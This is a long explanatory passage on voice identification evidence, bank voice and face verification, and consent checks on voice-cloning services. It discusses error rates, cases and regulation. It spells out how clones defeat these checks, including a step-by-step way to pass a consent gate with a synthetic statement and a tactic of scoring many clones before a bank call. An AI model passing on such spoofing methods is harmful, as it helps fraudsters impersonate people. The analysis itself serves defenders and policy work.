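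The odds that Anna made the recording also depend on the other evidence, so they aren't necessarily 40 to 1. If 200 other women were just as likely to have made it, the odds before the comparison were 1 to 200. Multiplying by 40 gives 40 to 200, or a probability of about 17%. If the only other suspect is an assistant coach, the odds start even and become 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

The second number in the ratio depends on how common Anna's kind of voice is, which Yang and colleagues call typicality. If 20% of pairs from different women were as similar as these two recordings, the ratio would be only 4. A witness who says "it sounds exactly like her" describes the similarity but usually doesn't know how many other women would sound just as much like her. The score in Greene's complaint also measures similarity without accounting for typicality.

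A third possible explanation is that someone cloned Anna's voice. If 70% of clones would resemble her real voice as closely as this recording does, the ratio for "Anna spoke" against "someone cloned her" is 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.1. The match was strong evidence that the speaker was Anna rather than the assistant coach, but it does little to distinguish Anna from a clone. If those two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the match raises the probability that Anna spoke only from 50% to 53%.

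Results from Barrington and colleagues suggest that human listeners have a similar problem. Their typical listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs from the same speaker, 80% of pairs with a clone, and 11% of pairs with a similar-sounding person. That answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 against a similar-sounding person but only 1.25 against a clone. This is a rough calculation based on listeners judging strangers' voices, and close friends might do better. But a friend saying "that's her" would be good evidence that she had spoken only if the friend could tell that most clones were fake.

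People who disown a recording because it doesn't sound like them aren't much more reliable. When Orepic and colleagues tested people with half-second clips, they said "that isn't me" to 87% of strangers' clips and 21% of their own. By those rates, the answer is about four times as likely when the voice is a stranger's. Longer clips would presumably raise this ratio, but an accurate clone would lower it, and the calculation assumes that the person is telling the truth.

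### Why a voice is not a fingerprint

Likelihood ratios replaced "voiceprint" comparison, which examiners used to draw much more confident conclusions. Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, promoted the voiceprint in 1962. An examiner compared spectrograms of the same words by eye and judged whether one person had spoken them. Kersta reported 99.65% accuracy, but in his tests the true speaker was always among the candidates and the recordings were made at about the same time.

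Later tests gave less favorable results. Researchers at Michigan State University had 29 trained examiners make almost 35,000 comparisons. Under conditions meant to resemble real cases, the examiners wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly ruled out the same speaker about 13% of the time. At those rates, a match would be about 15 times as likely if the recordings were of the same person than if they were not (87% ÷ 6%), which is useful evidence but much weaker than a fingerprint match. A survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners found an error rate well under 1%, but the examiners had reached a decision in only about a third of the comparisons, presumably the easiest ones.

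US courts disagreed about whether to accept voice identification based on spectrograms. A California appeals court rejected it in 1968 after seven defense witnesses had attacked Kersta's claims. Ladefoged, one of the witnesses, compared the method to palmistry. Maine's highest court accepted this kind of evidence ten years later and left the jury to consider its weaknesses. By the late 1990s other approaches had largely replaced the method, although examiners in some countries still compare spectrograms.

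Yang and colleagues argue that the idea behind the voiceprint has outlasted the method. Some US laws still list a "voice print" as a unique biometric, and engineers often use the word for speaker embeddings. The researchers object that a voice is something people do, and do differently each time. Stress, illness, tiredness, the listener and the microphone all affect the sound. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted toward a more mainstream pronunciation over decades of Christmas broadcasts. Each speaker therefore has a range of sounds, which can overlap with another speaker's.

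Embeddings don't remove this variation. The researchers cite experiments showing that embeddings also carry information about the words spoken, the length of the clip and the recording channel. One recent system had an equal error rate of 0.39% on a standard benchmark, meaning that at a certain threshold it accepted 0.39% of impostors and rejected the same share of genuine speakers. But shouting, whispering or a change of microphone can make such systems much less accurate. Banks that check callers' voices face the same problem, as does anyone comparing a polished radio broadcast with a synthetic podcast.

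The researchers claim that nobody has shown each voice to be unique and stable, which doesn't prove that two people ever have exactly the same voice. They also claim that examiners don't need voices to be unique and stable to compare recordings. They are right about that, since the likelihood ratio of 40 in Anna's case would be just as useful if someone else had the same voice.

Cloning would be a problem even if every voice were unique. Software could copy the unique features, so a perfect match would not show that the person had spoken. The Pikesville recording would have been just as misleading if no one else sounded like Eiswert.

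Examiners can try to compare two explanations for a disputed clip, that the person spoke or that software imitated them. The review describes methods that use many genuine recordings to learn how a particular person pronounces individual speech sounds, then look for departures in the clip. The differences between real and cloned speech vary from speaker to speaker, so a profile of one person may expose faults that a general detector would miss. An attentive friend might listen for similar departures, but an examiner can measure each vowel and report an error rate. The differences also depend on the cloning system, which the examiner usually doesn't know.

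### What American courts accept

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(5), an ordinary witness in a US federal court may give an opinion about whose voice is on a recording if they have heard that person speak at any time in circumstances that connect the voice with the person. The witness doesn't have to be a close friend, and may have become familiar with the voice only after the disputed recording was made.

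The standard is deliberately low, requiring the side offering a recording to present only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. The other side can then dispute it, and the jury decides whom to believe. This made sense when the main danger was mistaking one person for another, because a listener who knows the speaker can often avoid that error. But the same listener can mistake a clone for the speaker. One of Eiswert's colleagues could have truthfully sworn that the voice sounded like his, and this might have been enough to put the recording before a jury as his own words.

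In a 2025 Lawfare article, the law professor Rebecca Wexler and the researchers who ran the voice-clone experiment, Barrington, Cooper and Farid, argued for a small change to the rule, which currently lists voice identification among the examples of evidence that satisfies the authentication requirement. Their version would say that such evidence *may* satisfy it, so that a judge could ask for more when there was reason to suspect a clone. Honest witnesses could still testify, and the change would add little burden in ordinary cases, but it would rely on judges to notice when a recording might be a clone.

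The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered a more elaborate test, a new Rule 901(c). Anyone who claimed that AI had fabricated a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a court to find that it had. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The first step is meant to stop people from disowning genuine recordings just by calling them deepfakes. It could also be hard on someone like Eiswert, who at first had little to offer except his denial and might need to pay an expert before a judge would take it seriously.

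In May 2025, the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve rather than publish it for comment, partly because courts had seen few disputes over deepfakes. It moved ahead with a different proposal, Rule 707, which was open for public comment until February 2026. Rule 707 would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. It might apply to a similarity score like the one in Greene's complaint if a party in federal court offered the score without an expert, but it wouldn't help a judge decide whether a recording was a clone. Neither rule is in force, and under the usual timetable Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

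Parties can already offer better evidence than a familiar listener's opinion, such as the original file, the phone that recorded it, messages sent at the time, or testimony from someone who was in the room. In Pikesville, the email account led police to a suspect they could not have identified by listening to the recording.

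## Voice and face checks at banks and other services

A bank has only moments to decide whether a caller is really a customer. Some banks rely partly on speaker verification, software that checks whether the caller's voice matches an enrolled customer's. Engineers built it to keep out other people's voices, but a clone imitates the customer's own voice, so the software may accept it.

### From enrollment to a decision

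Customers must first enroll. According to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*, they phone the bank, prove who they are in the usual way and agree to let it record their voice. The American investment company Fidelity needs no set phrase and builds its "voiceprint" from a short ordinary conversation. In modern systems, a neural network typically turns the customer's speech into a speaker embedding, which the company stores.

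On each later call, the same network makes a new embedding, and the software calculates how similar it is to the stored one. If the similarity score is above a fixed threshold, the caller passes.

Any threshold will produce some mistakes, because Anna's voice varies from call to call and some other women sound like her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her own calls score 0.70 on average and other women's calls 0.20, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, the bank wrongly rejects about 2.3% of Anna's calls and wrongly accepts 0.13% of the other women's. Raising the threshold to 0.57 cuts wrong acceptances to about 0.01%, but the bank then wrongly rejects almost 10% of Anna's calls.

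The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology require biometric checks, such as those that use faces or fingerprints, to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. They also recommend rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users. By the formula used for listeners, a system that just meets both targets has a d′ of about 5.4, compared with less than 2 for people recognizing their own voices from half-second clips.

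Companies usually prefer false rejections to false acceptances, because a rejected customer can try again or prove their identity another way. Fidelity, for example, falls back on security questions. But a fraudster who fails the voice check may get the same questions, so the check may not protect an account from someone who knows the answers.

False rejections also cause problems for customers. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and banks, describes a Santander customer, Miss P, who had no mobile phone and didn't bank online. Voice recognition had worked for her before, but she couldn't use it on April 3. She wanted to put money into a tax-free savings account, and the tax year was about to end. Santander later set up a security code for her and offered £50 in compensation.

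### Why clones score well

The one-in-10,000 target covers only impostors who don't try to sound like the customer, and NIST warns that such rates don't account for active impersonation. Cloning software makes active impersonation possible. Its speaker encoder is typically trained on the same task that the bank's software performs, so the two represent voices in similar ways, even if they use different networks. A clone that stays close to its target embedding will therefore probably score well at the bank too.

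If clones of Anna's voice averaged 0.65 on the bank's scale, with the same spread as before, the strict threshold of 0.57 would let in about 79% of them. To let in only 2%, the bank would have to raise the threshold to 0.85, which would also reject 93% of Anna's own calls. A fraudster could improve the odds by generating dozens of versions, scoring them with free speaker-recognition software and playing the bank the highest-scoring one.

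Fidelity tells customers that nobody can steal their voiceprint, because the company stores an encrypted representation and not a recording. This may protect the stored voiceprint, but a fraudster can instead clone a customer's voice from a video the customer has posted.

Fidelity also adjusts each voiceprint as the customer makes more calls. This should help as Anna's voice ages. But if a clone ever passes the check, the software could adjust her voiceprint toward the clone, making the next fraudulent call easier, unless the company prevents this.

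### Checking for synthetic speech

Companies can add a liveness check, which tests whether the voice comes from a living person rather than a recording or clone. In the simplest kind, the caller must repeat random words. This stops someone who has only an old recording of Anna, but a fraudster with a cloning tool can type the words and play the result.

A synthetic-speech detector is harder to get around. Engineers train it on real and synthetic speech to find traces left by speech-generating software, regardless of whose voice the software imitates. The bank then has one program to check who is speaking and another to check whether the speech is real, and a cloned voice has to pass both.

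Services can also check the call itself. According to Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026), the American brokerage checks the caller's phone company, device and network, and listens for the background noise of a live setting. The device check is especially useful because improving a voice clone doesn't change the phone it comes from. Schwab says its technology can recognize a fake that sounds like the customer, but it gives no error rates.

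Error rates matter because most callers are genuine. Suppose one call in 100 is synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of the clones but flags 2% of real callers. In 10,000 calls, it would catch 90 clones and flag 198 real people, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. One in 100 is a plausible rate. American Banker's *Michigan credit union blocks fraud with deepfake detection* cites an estimate by Pindrop, which sells detection software, that one in every 106 calls is a deepfake.

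Even a correct warning doesn't prove fraud, since Anna might have lost her voice and be phoning with a clone of it.

Employees might correct some of the software's mistakes, but the two studies that Sun and colleagues compare disagree about this. In one, people and detectors tended to fail on the same kinds of fakes, which would make an employee a poor backup. In the other, people recognized genuine speech more often than several detectors did, and noticed some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed. If that result holds for phone calls, employees could at least recognize some of the real customers whom the software flagged as fake.

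The software does seem to detect some deepfake calls. Michigan State University Federal Credit Union started using it in 2024 and identified $2.57 million in "fraud exposure" from deepfake calls in one year, according to America's Credit Unions' *When the voice on the phone isn't your member*. Exposure presumably means money at risk, not money lost, and the figure depends on how often the software was right.

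### What listeners notice in the VIPBench experiment

Some voice clones may pass verification software but still sound like somebody else to a person. *VIPBench*, a study published in November 2026 by two researchers at Northwestern University, examines this difference and suggests that banks could use it.

The researchers collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard two clips at a time and said whether the same person was speaking. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, whom the researchers sorted into groups of five with the same gender and similar ages and accents, such as Southern or New York English. When a pair involved two different people, both came from the same group. The researchers made the clones with a 2025-era model from Cartesia, the company whose software VoiceMorph used.

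| What listeners heard after a real recording | Answers of "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A recording of someone else in the group | 26% |
| A clone of someone else in the group | 27% |

The remaining 8,100 of the 9,800 pairs used blends of two cloned voices. As the first speaker's share of the blend rose from nearly 0% to 100%, "same speaker" answers rose from 24% to 55%.

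Listeners took a clone and its original for different people in 41% of their answers, and they made the same mistake about two genuine recordings of one person in 31%. Cloning apparently added only about ten percentage points, so the 41% figure is less reassuring about fraud than it sounds. The comparison is fairly good because the researchers made each clone from the same recording they used in the matching genuine pair.

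Most of these listeners were effectively strangers to the speakers. They also had to name the first speaker from a list of four or answer "I don't know", and in 78% of cases they didn't pick the right name. People who knew the speakers well would probably have accepted more of the genuine recordings, but the main results can't show how many clones they would have accepted.

The researchers then tested how well 11 speech models predicted the listeners' answers. For each pair, they compared a model's similarity score with the share of listeners who had said "same speaker". The best model, Resemblyzer, explained 43% of the variation between pairs. No model could have explained all of it, because listeners disagreed with one another. The researchers estimated the maximum at 70.5%, based on how well one random half of the listeners predicted the other half. Resemblyzer explained 61% of that maximum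 (0.430 ÷ 0.705).

Resemblyzer had a 12% error rate when identifying the actual speakers. Four other models had error rates below 2% but predicted the listeners' answers no better than Resemblyzer did. A bank that buys the most accurate verification software therefore won't necessarily get the software that best reflects how people hear voices.

### Could software learn from listeners?

The Northwestern researchers propose training a model on human judgments so that it could flag clones that ordinary verification software accepts but people would hear as somebody else. When a model gave a synthetic clip a high similarity score, people called it the "same speaker" less often than for real recordings with the same score. This result held for all 11 models and supports the proposal, since people seem to hear differences that the embeddings don't capture.

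But nobody has trained such a model yet, and the listeners' answers suggest that it would catch few clones. A majority of listeners answered "different speakers" for only 26% of the clone pairs. The published totals imply that a majority also did so for roughly 17% of the genuine pairs from separate recordings. If a bank used software that predicted the majority's answer perfectly, it would turn away about one real customer in six and still let in most of the clones.

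If the bank also rejected pairs that split listeners evenly, it would catch 42% of the clones and reject about 18% of the genuine pairs. Many of the ties may be due to chance, though, because each clone pair had only about ten judgments, compared with about 40 for each genuine pair.

The clones that such software caught would also be the less dangerous ones. A bank wants to keep out a clone even if it sounds exactly like Anna, but a model trained on listeners' judgments would accept it. A synthetic-speech detector is at least designed for the right task, which is distinguishing synthetic speech from real speech. The new model might still be useful as an extra check that leads to further questions rather than a rejection. To find out, researchers would have to count how many clones it caught that verification software and a detector had both missed, preferably on real phone lines.

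### Face checks

Face checks work much the same way. The software turns a camera picture into an embedding, compares it with a stored one and applies a threshold. An attacker can hold a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera, which is known as a presentation attack. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a synthetic video directly into the software.

Liveness checks for faces may look for depth or ask the user to turn their head. A printed photograph fails these checks, but a video of a generated face that can turn on request may pass. To stop an injection attack, the service has to check that the picture came from a genuine camera. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added criteria for detecting injection.

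NIST requires face systems to detect presentation attacks and says that tests should show a success rate below 7% for attackers. That is not a very demanding figure. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker would get in about half the time within ten attempts, and NIST allows ten failures in a row before the system must impose a 30-second delay. (A fake that fails once will often fail again, so the true figure is probably lower.)

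The attacker also needs the customer's phone or another physical device, because NIST allows biometrics only in combination with one. When Anna unlocks a banking app with her face, her phone can do the comparison itself and then use a secret key that never leaves the phone. Someone without the phone then can't use even a perfect clone of her face to log in.

### Official guidance and the banks

The NIST guidelines are much stricter about voices, stating that comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". NIST wrote the guidelines for US government services, so private banks don't have to follow them.

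NIST's general objections to biometrics are that a match is only ever probable and that faces and voices aren't secret. Both objections apply equally to the two. A likely reason NIST treats voices more harshly is that a bank answering an ordinary phone call can't inspect the caller's microphone or be sure the sound came from one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same case to bankers at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, calling it "crazy" that some institutions still accepted voiceprints and saying AI had "fully defeated" them (Fortune, 2025). His claim is fair if the voice is the only proof of identity, but too sweeping for a system that also checks the device and looks for synthetic speech, since a clone alone won't necessarily pass.

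Voice login is still widely available, including at Lloyds, Fidelity, Schwab and Vanguard. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds account in 2023 with a voice clone made from five minutes of his speech. Lloyds kept voice login despite this. Cloning tools and bank software have both changed since then, so his success doesn't show whether a clone would work today.

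Organizations differ in how much they rely on the voice. Vanguard also requires security codes. In Hong Kong, HSBC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the bank has added other controls, partly because the regulator requires customers to prove their identity in more than one way. At Services Australia, which pays government benefits, callers with a voiceprint don't need a PIN or answers to security questions, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*. A convincing clone could do far more damage there, unless the agency has other protections it doesn't advertise.

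Banks had good reason to adopt voice checks, because a criminal who had stolen or guessed enough personal details could answer security questions and pass as a customer. HSBC UK (2021) reported that attempted telephone fraud had fallen by half in a year and credited its voice system with protecting almost £249 million. These figures come from the bank and predate cheap voice cloning. But security questions haven't become any safer since, so a bank that dropped voice login and went back to them might gain nothing.

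The companies that supply the technology have been quicker to withdraw. Amazon stopped taking new customers for its voice-checking service in May 2025 and planned to end support on May 20, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that Google removed its service from its website two months after Amazon's announcement. Microsoft, which bought the market leader in 2022, has cut back its team.

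Clones are only part of the explanation. A consultant Mitchell interviewed said that Amazon and Google had never fully met the needs of large banks, and that the growing risk of an embarrassing breach made it easier to leave. Specialist companies still sell voice checks, and it is hard to find a bank that has publicly announced giving up voice login.

### Employees who know the client

Zack Rosebrock, Schwab's head of online-crime research, says that "when the target knows the person supposedly speaking, the deception usually falls apart". If he is right, an adviser who has known Anna for ten years would be a valuable check on any software.

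The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Friends and partners know a voice in fine detail, but the German professor's colleagues failed to detect most clones of his voice, and the Arup employee trusted fake versions of familiar people. There seems to be no experiment with bank employees and their clients.

Most call-center employees have never spoken to the caller, so the results for strangers apply to them. American Banker describes an informal demonstration in which a man played a real recording and a clone of his voice at industry conferences, and 80% of people chose the clone as the real one. If people had guessed, about half would have chosen the clone, so the audiences probably heard a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The real recording may have been the worse of the two. One voice at a few conferences is too little evidence for the article's claim that detecting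 a deepfake by ear is "an impossible task" for employees.

Knowing Anna's habits is probably more useful to an adviser than recognizing her voice. The adviser may know that she never sends money abroad, or that she always emails before a large transfer. This helps the adviser judge whether Anna really made the request, which they can't determine from the voice or the software. Researchers could compare the two by calling advisers with clones of their own clients' voices, making typical requests in some calls and strange ones in others.

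### Playing the customer a recording

A bank that records its calls could also ask customers whether a recorded voice is theirs. If Anna disputes a transfer, for example, an employee could play her the call in which she seems to order it.

The experiments give reasons to be careful with this question. Anna might correctly recognize her voice in an accurate clone and answer "yes, that's me" about a call she never made. She might also reject a genuine recording, as some people did with short clips of their own voices. Asking whether the recording is real would be better. In the most encouraging test so far, speakers told real recordings of themselves from synthetic ones with 87% accuracy. If they mistook clones for real recordings as often as the reverse, an honest answer of "fake" would be nearly seven times as likely for a clone as for a real call.

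That evidence is useful, but it comes from people who were listening for clones and had no money at stake. A customer who regrets a transfer has a reason to call the recording fake, and the bank has a reason to disbelieve even honest customers.

Anna's memory of whether she called should be more reliable than her judgment of whether the recorded voice is hers. The employee could ask whether she phoned on Tuesday and what she requested before playing the recording. Doctored videos have led people to believe they did things they hadn't done, and a convincing recording of a routine phone call might have the same effect on Anna if she heard it first, especially if she calls the bank often.

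Playback can't prevent fraud during the call, because a fraudster would also answer yes to "is this you?" The bank would have to reach the real customer some other way, and it could then ask them about the transfer directly.

### A second channel

Banks can guard against cloned voices with what security specialists call out-of-band verification. Xavier (2025) explains in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that a request arriving through one channel needs confirmation through a separate one, so an attacker has to control both. When a caller with Anna's voice asks for a transfer, the bank could send the amount and the recipient's name to the app on her phone and wait for her approval. Like a family's call-back, this works however good the clone is.

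None of the listening experiments tested a second channel. They support it only indirectly, by showing how unreliable the alternatives are.

Some second channels are safer than others. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", meaning a service may use them only if it accepts the risk, warns its users and offers another option. A fraudster posing as the bank can also persuade a customer to read out any code that the customer would normally type in. Passkeys avoid this by using a secret key on the customer's device that works only with the genuine website. Chase has begun to introduce them, according to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*.

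The second channel can also protect customers from callers who pretend to be the institution. According to iTnews' *ATO adds in-app call verification to stop scams*, the Australian Taxation Office logged almost 7,500 reports of people impersonating it in July 2025 and now lets taxpayers check in its app whether a call is genuine.

Confirmation in an app helps much less when the fraudster has deceived the customer rather than the bank. If Anna's mother believes Anna is in jail, she will approve the payment herself, and every check will correctly show that the request came from her. The bank could still delay an unusual payment or alert someone she has named in advance, as Chase does for risky wire transfers.

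Apps also don't work for people like Miss P, who has no mobile phone. The bank would need to give her a small device that generates codes, call her on a landline number it already has on file, or have her visit a branch.

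## Cloning products that ask for consent

Companies that supply voice-cloning software can try to prevent fraud earlier than a bank can, by checking that the voice's owner consented before the clone is made. Some ask the owner to read a sentence aloud and compare that recording with the voice to be cloned, while others only require a ticked box confirming consent.

### What the companies ask for

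OpenAI limits voice cloning to approved customers. They upload a voice sample of up to a minute and a second recording, in which the speaker reads a fixed statement that the voice is theirs and that OpenAI may make a synthetic version of it. OpenAI rejects the second recording if the words differ from the script, and rejects the request if the two recordings seem to come from different people.

ElevenLabs applies its strictest check to professional voice clones, its slower product, which require at least 30 minutes of speech. According to ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*, users may clone only their own voice, even if someone else gives them permission. If Anna's football club wanted to use her voice, she would have to make the clone on her own account and share it. To verify the voice, the user reads lines into a microphone, and software compares them with the longer samples. ElevenLabs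 advises using the same equipment and tone of voice in both, so the check probably rejects some people cloning their own voice. A user who fails every attempt has to wait 24 hours or contact support.

An instant clone takes only a minute or two of speech. ElevenLabs' *Instant vs professional voice cloning* describes a less extensive check for these clones, in which users confirm that they have the right and the consent to copy the voice. However, ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* says both products include voice verification. If users only have to confirm that they have consent, the product with the weaker check is the one a fraudster would prefer, since a minute of someone's speech is much easier to find online than half an hour.

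Speechify, which makes software that reads text aloud, used to accept a speaker's name and email address from developers as proof that the speaker had consented to voice cloning. Since September 23, 2026, the speaker has had to read aloud a short-lived phrase that Speechify issues for each request. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company checks the words, compares the voice with the sample and keeps the recording. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months to switch because it considers unverified cloning a safety liability. Clones made under the old rules still work, including any made with an invented name.

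Apple introduced Personal Voice in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech. The user reads phrases shown on the screen, and the phone or computer itself builds the voice. The user can then type words for the device to speak aloud or on a call. Other apps need permission to use the voice. A fraudster could play a clone of somebody else's voice into the microphone, but would gain little because they would already have the clone.

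A company can also generate a voice without copying a particular person. OpenAI's customers can type a description, such as a warm adult voice with an American accent, and get a voice without any consent recording. OpenAI tells them not to request an imitation of a named person and warns that the voice may not be unique. A voice made this way could still resemble a real person by chance, which is how Google explains the similarity between its podcast host and David Greene.

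### Tests by outsiders

In March 2025, the American consumer organization Consumer Reports published the best-known test of these safeguards, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* It tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning.

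NBC Miami reports that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to tick a box saying they had the speaker's consent. Resemble AI required a recording made on the spot, but the testers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken statement of consent, which NBC Miami describes as hard to fake except by cloning the voice with another service. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered this check easy to bypass too.

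Both descriptions of Descript's check are fair. It would stop someone who had only Descript and an old recording, but four competing products in the same test would have produced the statement Descript requires for anyone who ticked a box.

Consumer Reports recommended requiring a unique spoken statement for each clone and watermarking the output, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A watermark, a hidden signal in the audio that software can detect, wouldn't prevent an unauthorized clone, but it could help investigators show that a recording was synthetic.

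In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED how they verified consent. Her letters, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cite the Consumer Reports test and a 2024 investigation by the news outlet Proof, which found that most of eight cloning platforms made little or no attempt to check for consent. Hassan also asked how many unauthorized clones the companies had caught before generating them and how many they had caught only afterward. Those numbers would be valuable because outside tests can show that a safeguard fails but can't measure how often people exploit the failure.

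ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews to find misuse (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Blocking famous voices makes sense for preventing political hoaxes, but it doesn't protect Anna, whose voice the company has no reason to recognize.

A later test suggests that a spoken check can verify very little. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA and dated July 27, accuses Speechify of deceptive practices. The testers say that its consumer product displayed a script for users to read but accepted a recording of any other words, and that users could skip the script by uploading a file. They report cloning the voices of a private person and Joe Biden, and having the Biden clone repeat a message from a fraudulent 2024 robocall.

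If these allegations from a draft complaint are accurate, the display was worse than a plain checkbox in one respect, because users might assume that Speechify was verifying something. Speechify's September change addresses this by checking the words, but it applies to the developer product, and the company does not link it to the complaint.

### What a spoken statement proves

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses the term "voice consent gate" in *Voice Cloning with Consent* for a safeguard that prevents software from cloning a voice until the speaker has explicitly agreed.

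A typical consent check has two steps. The software transcribes the statement and compares it with the required words. It then uses speaker verification to compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample. Speaker verification should catch a fraudster who reads the statement aloud and uploads one of Anna's speeches as the sample. If the fraudster instead submits two clips of Anna's speeches, the voices match, but the check fails because the words are wrong.

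The fraudster can pass both steps with a synthetic statement. The fraudster clones Anna's voice from a video, using a tool with no real consent check, then types in the consent sentence and saves the audio. The fraudster submits the video as the sample and the synthetic speech as the statement. The words match exactly, and the voices probably match well enough, just as a clone can match a customer's voice at a bank.

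Anna's bank recorded her voice after checking her identity another way, so it has a reliable recording to compare a caller with. But the cloning company may know nothing about Anna except what is in the two files. If the fraudster supplied both, a match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

Single-use phrases like Speechify's improve on a fixed sentence like OpenAI's. OpenAI's sentence is public and names neither the customer nor the speaker, so if Anna recorded it for one company, somebody who obtained the file could try uploading it for another. A phrase that Speechify has just issued won't be in any old recording of Anna, and her recording of it can't be submitted for a second clone. But cloning software can generate a new phrase as easily as a familiar one, so single-use phrases alone don't stop synthetic consent recordings.

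To make consent harder to fake with synthetic speech, a company could require a live microphone and run a synthetic-speech detector on the statement. Detection should be easier here than at a bank, because the company can insist on clean audio and an honest user loses little by having to try again. But retries also help attackers, as they do with face checks, so the company should limit attempts.

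ElevenLabs acknowledges that verification can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person requesting the clone. It says verification shows only that this person was present and took part. If someone played a synthetic statement into the microphone, the company would learn nothing about Anna even from that person's participation.

A company that verifies its customers' identities, for example with an official document, is more likely to find anyone who misuses its product. But verifying Peter's identity doesn't show that Anna agreed to let him clone her. To check that, the company would have to contact Anna independently, as a bank does when it confirms a transfer. It would need a phone number or address that it knew was hers and that hadn't just come from Peter.

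Even a genuine consent statement may leave the terms unclear. Microsoft asks speakers to give their own name and the name of the company that will use the clone, which makes the recording more useful in a later dispute than OpenAI's sentence. But the speaker says only "I am aware" that the company will create and use a synthetic voice, and a person can be aware of that and still object. Neither company's sentence covers what the clone may say or when permission ends, so those terms need a separate contract.

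Speaker verification also would not have prevented the dispute between Lovo and the two actors, who willingly recorded their own voices but say they never agreed to have them used in a commercial product.

### A face with its owner's permission

OpenAI tried a similar system for faces. Its Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people add a "cameo" of themselves to AI-generated videos. A user made a short recording of their face and voice, turning their head and saying numbers as instructed. They could then choose who else could put them in videos: everyone, mutual followers, selected people or nobody. They could also see and delete videos that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could withdraw permission.

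The face check had the same basic weakness as the voice checks. Within about a day of the launch, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had got past Sora's identity check using existing footage of well-known people. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such checks fail, but its result is consistent with what Consumer Reports found for voices.

Access to drafts was more useful than the initial consent, because it let people object to a particular scene. Anna might be happy for a friend to put her on a football pitch but not in a political advertisement. When she gave permission, she couldn't have listed every scene she would dislike.

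A court dispute with the video-greeting company Cameo forced OpenAI to rename the feature "characters", and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Neither the closure nor a withdrawal of permission could remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

### Asking owners to approve the likeness

Someone has to decide whether a finished clone is good enough. OpenAI advises customers to try several samples and choose the one that works best. At ElevenLabs, the voice owner usually decides this for a professional clone, because the owner controls the account. The owner is the right person to decide whether anyone may use the clone, but may not be the best judge of how closely it matches the voice other people hear.

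According to Niu and colleagues, listeners who knew a speaker could tell clones from recordings, while strangers as a group could not. Voice owners did no better with their own clones than with a friend's, so an owner seems about as able as a friend to notice that a voice is synthetic, though they may object to different things.

Suppose Anna compares three versions of her clone and chooses the deepest because it sounds most like the voice she hears when she speaks. Her friends have always heard her voice without the bone-conducted sound that makes it deeper to her, so they might find her choice the least accurate. They might also notice that all three versions stress the wrong words or sound too smooth, which may be why the friends in Rosi and colleagues' study tended to prefer the recordings.

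Vanity may also influence Anna's choice, as it can when people choose among versions of their own faces. No experiment seems to have tested this with cloned voices, but someone who prefers a clearer, livelier version of their own voice might approve a clone that friends find slightly off.

The sample Anna records can lead her and her friends to disagree about whether her clone sounds like her. ElevenLabs warns that a clone reproduces the style of the samples, including pauses and every "uhm" that the user leaves in. If Anna reads a script, her clone will sound like someone reading a script. She may approve it because it resembles the recording she has just made, while her friends compare it with the way she talks over dinner. Instant clones also may not reproduce unusual accents well, according to ElevenLabs, and users can't change the accent of a finished clone without starting again with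 different samples.

A better approval process would play Anna a recent recording of herself before the clones, so that she could get used to hearing her voice as others hear it. Two or three friends could then rank the same clones without knowing which she preferred. Their ranking would help her find the clone that sounds most like her, but she could still reject a version that everyone else liked. She might reasonably dislike a perfect copy or refuse to have a clone at all.

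### Voices for people who are losing speech

The strongest case for cloning is voice banking, in which people record their voices while they can still speak so that a computer can later speak for them. Some have a disease that can gradually take away speech, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), also called motor neurone disease. Older systems often produced voices with only a limited likeness to the speaker's. They also often needed hours of recordings, which many people whose speech had already changed could not provide.

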